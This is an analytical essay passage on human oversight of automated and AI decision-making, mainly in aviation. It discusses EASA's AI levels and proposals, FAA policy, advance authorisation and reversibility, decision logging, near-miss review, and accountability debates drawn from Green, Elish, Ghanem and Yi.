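The pilot's final authority settles who decides when people disagree and who answers for the flight, but it does not require software to wait for the pilot's approval. Certification rules determine what the equipment may do by itself. In the United States, for example, each pilot must be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly, but the FAA has approved Airbus flight controls with limits that pilots cannot exceed in normal operation. A pilot can therefore have full legal authority over an aircraft that does not respond to the stick, as the captain of Qantas 72 did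 for about two seconds.

The duty to follow a resolution advisory narrows the pilot's choice further.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act's oversight requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, which the Act leaves to the EU's aviation regulation. The Act requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI systems "into account" when it writes detailed rules under that regulation. The Omnibus extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law, including the rules on aircrew, flight operations and airports.

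Because "taking into account" is weaker than applying, an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy only the aviation rules that eventually reflect Article 14, not the article itself. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should also respect the technical specifics of aviation and leave its existing certification system unchanged. The EU's aviation agency, EASA, therefore has more freedom to adapt human oversight to fast decisions than a maker of face recognition software.

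### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share decisions with people, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The finer divisions below come from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the blogger mefby's summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Position of the person |
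|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | None, because it takes no part in a decision |
| 1A | Helps a person perceive the situation | Makes every decision | In the loop |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Makes every decision | In the loop |
| 2A | Decides and acts to help with the person's goal | Oversees it and can override it | On the loop |
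| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Oversees it and can override it | On the loop |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Steps in from a distance when alerted | On the loop, if there is time |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Nothing during the operation | Out of the loop |

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people can override a system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. When EASA (2026) announced the concept paper, it instead distinguished the two levels by whether the person is remotely present or absent during the operation.

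The two tests usually give the same answer, but not always. Suppose an air taxi's software alerts a remote supervisor half a second before it swerves to avoid another aircraft. The supervisor is out of the loop for the swerve, even though the flight looks like Level 3A because the supervisor is present and has an override button. Classifying the whole operation can hide this, so a regulator would also need to know how much time is available for each kind of decision.

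### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes them as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover only Levels 1 and 2, and set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these standards to each area of aviation.

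Under the first proposal, a certified system could not keep learning in service. Engineers would train it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change, so the version in the air would always be an approved one. Organisations would have to monitor the system for deteriorating performance, and EASA would initially limit how critical its function could be.

Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. So Europe had no binding rules specifically for AI in aircraft, even at the lower levels. Manufacturers can still apply for approval under special conditions, which EASA writes for individual projects.

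### Safeguards when nobody is watching

Level 3 appears only in the concept paper, whose third version EASA released as a draft on 3 June 2026. Concept papers are not binding, and EASA uses them to try out ideas before it proposes rules. Comments on the draft were due by 12 August, and EASA still called it "Proposed Issue 03" in its paper for the September conference.

As mefby summarises it, the draft offers two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the human supervisor's job. This resembles run-time assurance and could work in fractions of a second.

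According to mefby, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14. Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with the article's wording, which requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system. EASA could answer that people design and approve the overseeing software, or that aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account. The second answer is stronger, because if software designed by people counted as oversight by natural persons, almost any automatic system would meet the requirement.

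In practice, remote oversight depends on the system detecting that it needs help, and a learned component can be wrong without any sign of trouble. Even if the system sends an alert, the remote person has to understand a situation they were not following, which took car drivers several seconds or more.

The draft also contains an idea called net safety benefit, under which EASA could require one level less assurance that an AI system works correctly if the system makes flying safer overall. This would never apply where a failure would have the most catastrophic consequences. Garmin made a similar argument for Autoland, and it has the same weakness when a healthy pilot is on board.

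### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It told Halldale that regulators should not give current AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach their outputs, and warns that a system may invent an answer in conditions it was not built for.

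This objection applies to Level 2 as well as Level 3, since a Level 2 system already decides and acts under human oversight. EASA replies that the requirements should grow with the system's authority and the harm a failure could cause. Low-risk uses could then advance faster, while critical ones would need more evidence and stronger oversight. EASA also argues that putting a person in the loop is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of recovery.

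The association has good grounds for its concern about evidence, because EASA also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. But the association's demand that people make every decision would rule out a learned system in cases where people are too slow. If such a system had a verified monitor and a better safety record than the alternatives, requiring a human decision could lead to deaths. Pilots also have a professional interest in keeping decisions in the cockpit, although that does not make their technical concerns wrong.

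The disagreement may have no practical effect for some time. Mitchell says EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B before 2050. EASA's conference paper gives no dates and describes likely near-term uses as gradual improvements in support for people.

### The FAA's position

In its July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA plans to work within existing certification rules, start with lower-risk uses and build on experience. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. A particular version of learned AI can be tested and approved like other software, while learning AI would need continuing checks.

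The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person. It reasons that responsibility belongs to the people who design and use a system, and that treating the machine as a colleague blurs this. EASA's Level 2B, by contrast, is based on the idea of a human-AI team. The two agencies agree more on whether a system may learn in flight, which neither is ready to treat as routine.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that would further reduce the pilot's role in drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Nobody would steer by hand. A flight coordinator would monitor the drones and intervene when necessary, and the operating company would carry the main responsibility. One coordinator might watch several aircraft, so the time available to deal with each would depend on how many needed attention at once.

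### How the rules compare

In the table, "required" means that a decision must wait for a person's approval, and "optional" means that the rules let the operator choose whether it waits. "Impossible" means that there is too little time for approval, and "excluded" means that the rules forbid waiting for it. The times are typical values, some from the earlier examples.

| Decision | Available time | Prior human approval | Rule |
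|---|---|---|---|
| EU police start using live face recognition | Usually days | Required, but in an emergency police can apply up to 24 hours later | AI Act, Article 5 |
| EU police arrest someone after a live match | About 20 seconds | Required | AI Act, Article 5 |
| A company in the EU acts on a remote biometric match | About 20 seconds | Required from two people, from December 2027 | AI Act, Article 14 |
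| An EU bank refuses a loan | Minutes to days | Optional if an exception applies, otherwise required | GDPR, Article 22 |
| A US school's gun alert goes to the police | Minutes | Optional | Local procedures |
| A US warship fires at an incoming missile | Seconds | Optional, but an operator must supervise | Directive 3000.09 |
| An AI system acts at Level 2 in European aviation | Varies | Optional, but a person must oversee it | NPA 2025-07, not yet binding |
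| An airline crew responds to a resolution advisory | 5 seconds | Excluded: the crew must follow it unless that would endanger the aircraft | ICAO rules |
| A fighter pulls out of a dive | Less than a second | Impossible | US Air Force requirements, set in advance |
| A bank sends an instant euro transfer | At most 10 seconds | Impossible for bank staff | Instant Payments Regulation |
| An EU bank declines a card payment | Tenths of a second | Impossible, with a right to later review if the effect is serious | GDPR, Article 22 |
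| A US broker blocks a faulty order | Microseconds | Impossible, so automatic limits are compulsory | SEC Rule 15c3-5 |

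## Deciding in advance and answering afterwards

When nobody has time to approve an action, people can still decide beforehand what the machine may do and examine afterwards what it did.

### What an authorisation contains

An authorisation in advance names an accountable person, the actions the machine may take, the limits on them, the conditions that end the permission, and a fallback. Ghanem (2026) calls the permitted range an "action envelope" in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. He writes about software that protects computer networks, where an attack can do its damage before anyone responds. In one of his examples, the software blocks a suspicious sender by itself, but the block expires automatically.

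Ghanem separates three jobs that organisations often treat as one. An operator approves individual actions, a supervisor watches the machine and can stop it, and an accountable owner decides what the machine may do and answers for the results. The owner should not belong to the team that builds or runs the system, because that team would be judging its own work. A human must always decide whether to widen the machine's limits or retrain the model, and the organisation records who made the decision.

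### Must the action be reversible?

Ghanem places an action inside the envelope only if people can undo it within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action has to wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it at all. He also wants proof that undoing works. For example, software may disconnect a server by itself only if someone has tested the automatic restoration.

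A dive recovery nearly passes this test. An unnecessary pull-up usually leaves the jet higher than the pilot wanted, and the pilot can override it and try again. But if another jet is flying close above, the pull-up can cause a collision. A missile interception fails the test completely, because shooting down an airliner by mistake cannot be undone. Taken literally, the rule would forbid automatic missile defence even when a crew would die waiting for approval.

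Ghanem's detailed conditions are looser. They let a machine act at speed if people can undo the action or if an independent check can confirm that it is right. The dive recovery is easier to check, since engineers can compare the terrain map with the real ground. The interception is much harder to check, because the British Tornado failed to answer the Patriot's query and an enemy can use decoys. Where no good check exists and a mistake would be severe, Ghanem leaves the decision to a person, so the lack of time for human review is a problem again.

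The reversibility test also ignores the harm of doing nothing. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 20 people on a ship. Counting only deaths, firing is better if

chance that it is a missile × 20 > (1 − that chance) × deaths if it is not

If the object must be either a missile or a friendly jet with a crew of two, the system should fire when the chance of a missile is above 9%. If the alternative is an airliner with 150 people on board, the threshold is 88%. So a commander could reasonably authorise automatic fire in a closed military zone but refuse it for the same weapon beside an airline route. The authorisation for an irreversible action should state how sure the system must be and what independent information must confirm the danger.

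### An authorisation for locking school doors

Here is an invented example for a school district whose cameras look for guns:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Accountable person | The district superintendent, who does not run the alert system |
| Permitted action | Lock the outside doors on the school's approved list, all of which still open from inside |
| Trigger | A gun alert from an outdoor camera at the same school |
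| Limits | Three minutes, unless a reviewer extends it; at most two automatic lockings a day |
| Not permitted | Locking inside doors, sounding an alarm or calling the police |
| When it does not apply | During a fire alarm, breaks, arrival and departure |
| Who can reverse it | Any member of staff with a key card, or the front office, within ten seconds |
| Fallback | Staff lock the doors by hand |
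| What suspends the permission | A door that fails to open, an injury, a change to the software, or more than seven false lockings at one school in 30 days |
| Record | The images, the alert, the software version, and the times of locking, review and reopening |
| Review | A safety officer from outside the alert team examines every locking within two school days |
| Expiry | The end of the school year, unless the superintendent renews it |

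Whether people can undo an action in time depends on the situation as well as the action. Even if someone can unlock a door within ten seconds, pupils locked outside with a gunman could die in that time. This permission therefore does not apply when many pupils are outdoors.

The limit of seven false lockings is high enough that a school would rarely exceed it by chance. If false alerts came at random and at Baltimore County's rate, each of its schools would have about two false lockings in 30 days on average. About ten schools a month would then exceed a limit of four, but only about one school every four months would exceed a limit of seven.

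### What to record

Reviewers need to know what information an automated system had when it made a decision. Eding Yi, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, proposes in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) that aircraft AI record the information it received, the alternatives it evaluated and why it selected one. Yi also wants a clear procedure for every handover between an operator, an onboard system and a digital service.

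In a program with fixed rules, the reason for a decision is the rule that triggered it. A learned component's decision may have no reason that anyone can state, so the record should include the inputs, scores and software version to let engineers rerun the decision.

A log of actions leaves out failures to act. The gun that the software missed at Antioch High School produced no alert, so nobody could have found the mistake by reviewing alerts. Reviewers need another source to find these failures, such as police reports or tests with a dummy gun.

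### Finding near misses

A near miss is a mistake that happened to do no harm. Reviewers can look for near misses among overrides, cancelled alerts and actions that finished with almost no time to spare. Random samples can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed, but they have to be large. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who examines 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes. The reviewer would have to examine about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%, or about 3,000 if only one decision in 1,000 were wrong.

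An organisation with that many decisions to check may want to use a second program, which is useful only if the two programs make different mistakes. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this:

ratio = share of the first program's own mistakes that the checker misses / share of independently planted mistakes that it misses

A ratio of 1 means that the checker and the first program fail independently. If the checker misses 5% of the mistakes that testers plant but 20% of the first program's real mistakes, the ratio of the two rates is 4. Out of 1,000 real mistakes, the checker then misses 200 instead of the expected 50. This can happen if both programs learned from similar data. Human reviewers can lose their independence too, so Ghanem recommends that they record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

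Finding a problem doesn't help if the system keeps its permission to operate. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. The FAA relied on new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and the aircraft kept flying until the second crash four months later. If permission lapses automatically under conditions set beforehand, the burden of justification falls on those who want to restart the system instead of on those who want to stop it, who often face commercial pressure.

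### How aviation, policing and finance learn from mistakes

Aviation has the most developed system of later review. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The NTSB, for example, can't fine anyone, and US courts may not use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

American pilots and controllers can also report their own mistakes to a confidential programme that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it did not involve an accident or a crime.

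Such programmes still depend on trust. Aviation Today describes an EASA study suggesting that some staff on more flexible contracts are less willing to report fatigue, partly because they fear for their careers. The study drew on academic literature, incident reports, operators' data and surveys of workers, according to the European Transport Workers' Federation's *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns* (2026). A low number of reports may therefore reflect fear of reporting rather than safe flying.

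Policing has no comparable shared system. Depending on the place, an internal affairs unit, an inspector general, a prosecutor or a court may examine a wrongful stop, often to decide whether someone broke a rule. The Police Foundation, an American research group, set up an anonymous programme for reporting near misses, but it mainly covers dangers to officers. If officers recognise a false gun alert in time, people outside their department may learn nothing from it.

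In finance, the regulator that investigates a failure usually also punishes the firm responsible. The official accounts of the Knight Capital and Citigroup failures are as detailed as many accident reports, but both came with fines ($12 million in Knight's case). A broker that catches a large faulty order just in time has little reason to tell its competitors how it happened. US exchanges must report serious system failures to the SEC, but that rule does not cover most brokers. Whistleblower programmes cover violations rather than honest mistakes.

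### Does human oversight protect people or the system?

Some researchers doubt that the person supervising a machine should be responsible for it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. In one study, London police judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

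Green's second objection is that a human overseer makes a bad system look safe and gives its owners someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false face match, the three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify the system in writing before using it, with evidence that any human overseers can do their job. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve it. He defines human oversight as judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his remedy is a kind of authorisation in advance.

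Much of his evidence concerns people who use software to help decide on bail, welfare or arrests, and some of it is positive. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Public approval could also become a formality, or take longer than the time between software updates.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can blame an accident on someone who had little control over an automated system. She compares the person nearest the machine to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, whose pilots made real mistakes after the automation suddenly disengaged and left them to fly the aircraft.

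Blame fell on the nearest person after the Überlingen collision too. In February 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four other employees of Skyguide, the air traffic service, of negligent homicide.

### Why someone should still answer

Someone should still answer for the machine. If a designer, a manufacturer, an operator and a regulator share responsibility, each can blame the others, and nobody has a strong reason to withdraw a dangerous permission. Anna Dietrich, the certification consultant, told The Air Current that only a person, or an organisation made up of people, can be accountable.

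Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for whole flights, from taxiing to landing. Its vice president Brandon Suarez says that when the aircraft eventually fly without anyone on board, a remote pilot will remain accountable for safety. The company is therefore asking what information and controls a pilot would need to carry that accountability.

Ghanem holds the owner who sets the machine's limits accountable, rather than the operator. This answers Elish better, because the owner could have refused permission. But the owner can also become a scapegoat if the organisation grants the title without the power to stop the system.

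Yi proposes five conditions that apply to everyone from the designer to the human supervisor. They are a proposal, not an existing rulebook. The table applies them to the King Air flight in Colorado, whose conscious pilots let Autoland land the aircraft:

| Condition | Question | The Autoland flight |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | May the system make this decision? | Yes if a pilot is incapacitated; this crew relied on the captain's emergency powers |
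| Assurance | What evidence shows that it works in this situation? | Tests and analysis for a crew that can do nothing, but little public evidence about a crew supervising it |
| Auditability | Can someone reconstruct what happened? | Partly, from radio recordings and company statements, but no official findings seem to be public |
| Adaptability | Is the permission still valid when conditions change? | Unclear, because the approval did not plan for a crew that stayed conscious |
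| Answerability | Who can explain, correct and respond? | The captain for the flight, Garmin for the design and the FAA for the approval |

The conditions show where the arrangements were weak, but not what the crew should have done. Leaving Autoland on may have been the safest choice even though the assurance was incomplete. Yi's list is therefore more useful as a set of questions to settle before a flight than as a test of whether a decision was right.

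Green accepts that software may decide alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little human discretion. An emergency landing for an unconscious pilot could qualify. However, Green also expects the software to be open to inspection, and Garmin has not disclosed which requirements it relaxed. The decision needs more discretion when the pilots are conscious and a loss of pressure is unexplained. Green would presumably ask for evidence that pilots can supervise Autoland before anyone counted their supervision as a safeguard.

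Elish's argument fits the flight only partly. The Air Current concludes that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system. But they could have cancelled Autoland at any time, so it is fair to ask why they left it on. It would be much less fair to blame them for not knowing that Autoland cannot go around, because the manual supplement does not mention this.

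The pilots had to decide for themselves, while flying in cloud and ice, whether a conscious crew may leave Autoland on. The kind of accountable owner Ghanem describes would have decided this before the flight.

### What aviation professionals and the public accept

Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports an EASA survey of 231 aviation professionals whose work involves or is affected by AI. The survey, which closed in January 2024, described eight hypothetical uses of AI. In one, a system trained on earlier flights breaks off a landing by itself, though the pilot can override it. Of the 188 people who answered whether they would accept this, 50% said yes, 34% said no, and 16% had no opinion.

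Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one of the eight uses. Respondents felt least comfortable with AI that takes over a controller's work, because they expected controllers to lose the skills needed if it failed.

The survey also asked who should answer for a failure in which an AI air traffic controller let two aircraft get too close:

| | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
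| Air traffic service provider | 34% | 39% |
| Authority that approved or oversees it | 16% | 27% |
| Manufacturer | 15% | 15% |
| Designer | 23% | 13% |
| Human controller working with it | 13% | 6% |

Few respondents blamed the human controller, which is unsurprising because the AI had made the mistake. Respondents still worried about being blamed themselves. One wrote, "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine." Almost all (227 of 231) wanted rules on accountability.

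EASA recruited respondents partly through its own AI community, and 76% worked directly with AI systems. The results may therefore be weak evidence about pilots and controllers in general.

In early 2021, EASA surveyed 4,000 people in six European metropolitan areas about urban air mobility, which includes air taxis and delivery drones (AIN, *EASA Surveys Europeans To Assess Public Acceptance of Urban Air Mobility*, 2021). According to International Airport Review, 83% had a positive initial attitude, 71% were ready to try the services, and support was strong for medical and emergency flights. EASA warned that opinions might change once people experienced such flights. The figures do not show whether people would accept an aircraft that makes decisions when nobody can intervene.

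Acceptance can also grow with use. The aircraft maker Cirrus introduced a whole-aircraft parachute in 1998, and some pilots who used it faced criticism because they might have been able to land normally. Cirrus now credits it with saving 270 lives, and pilots widely accept it. Dietrich expects the Colorado landing to help make systems like Autoland normal too, although Autoland's reputation is based on one emergency, compared with more than two decades of use for the parachute.
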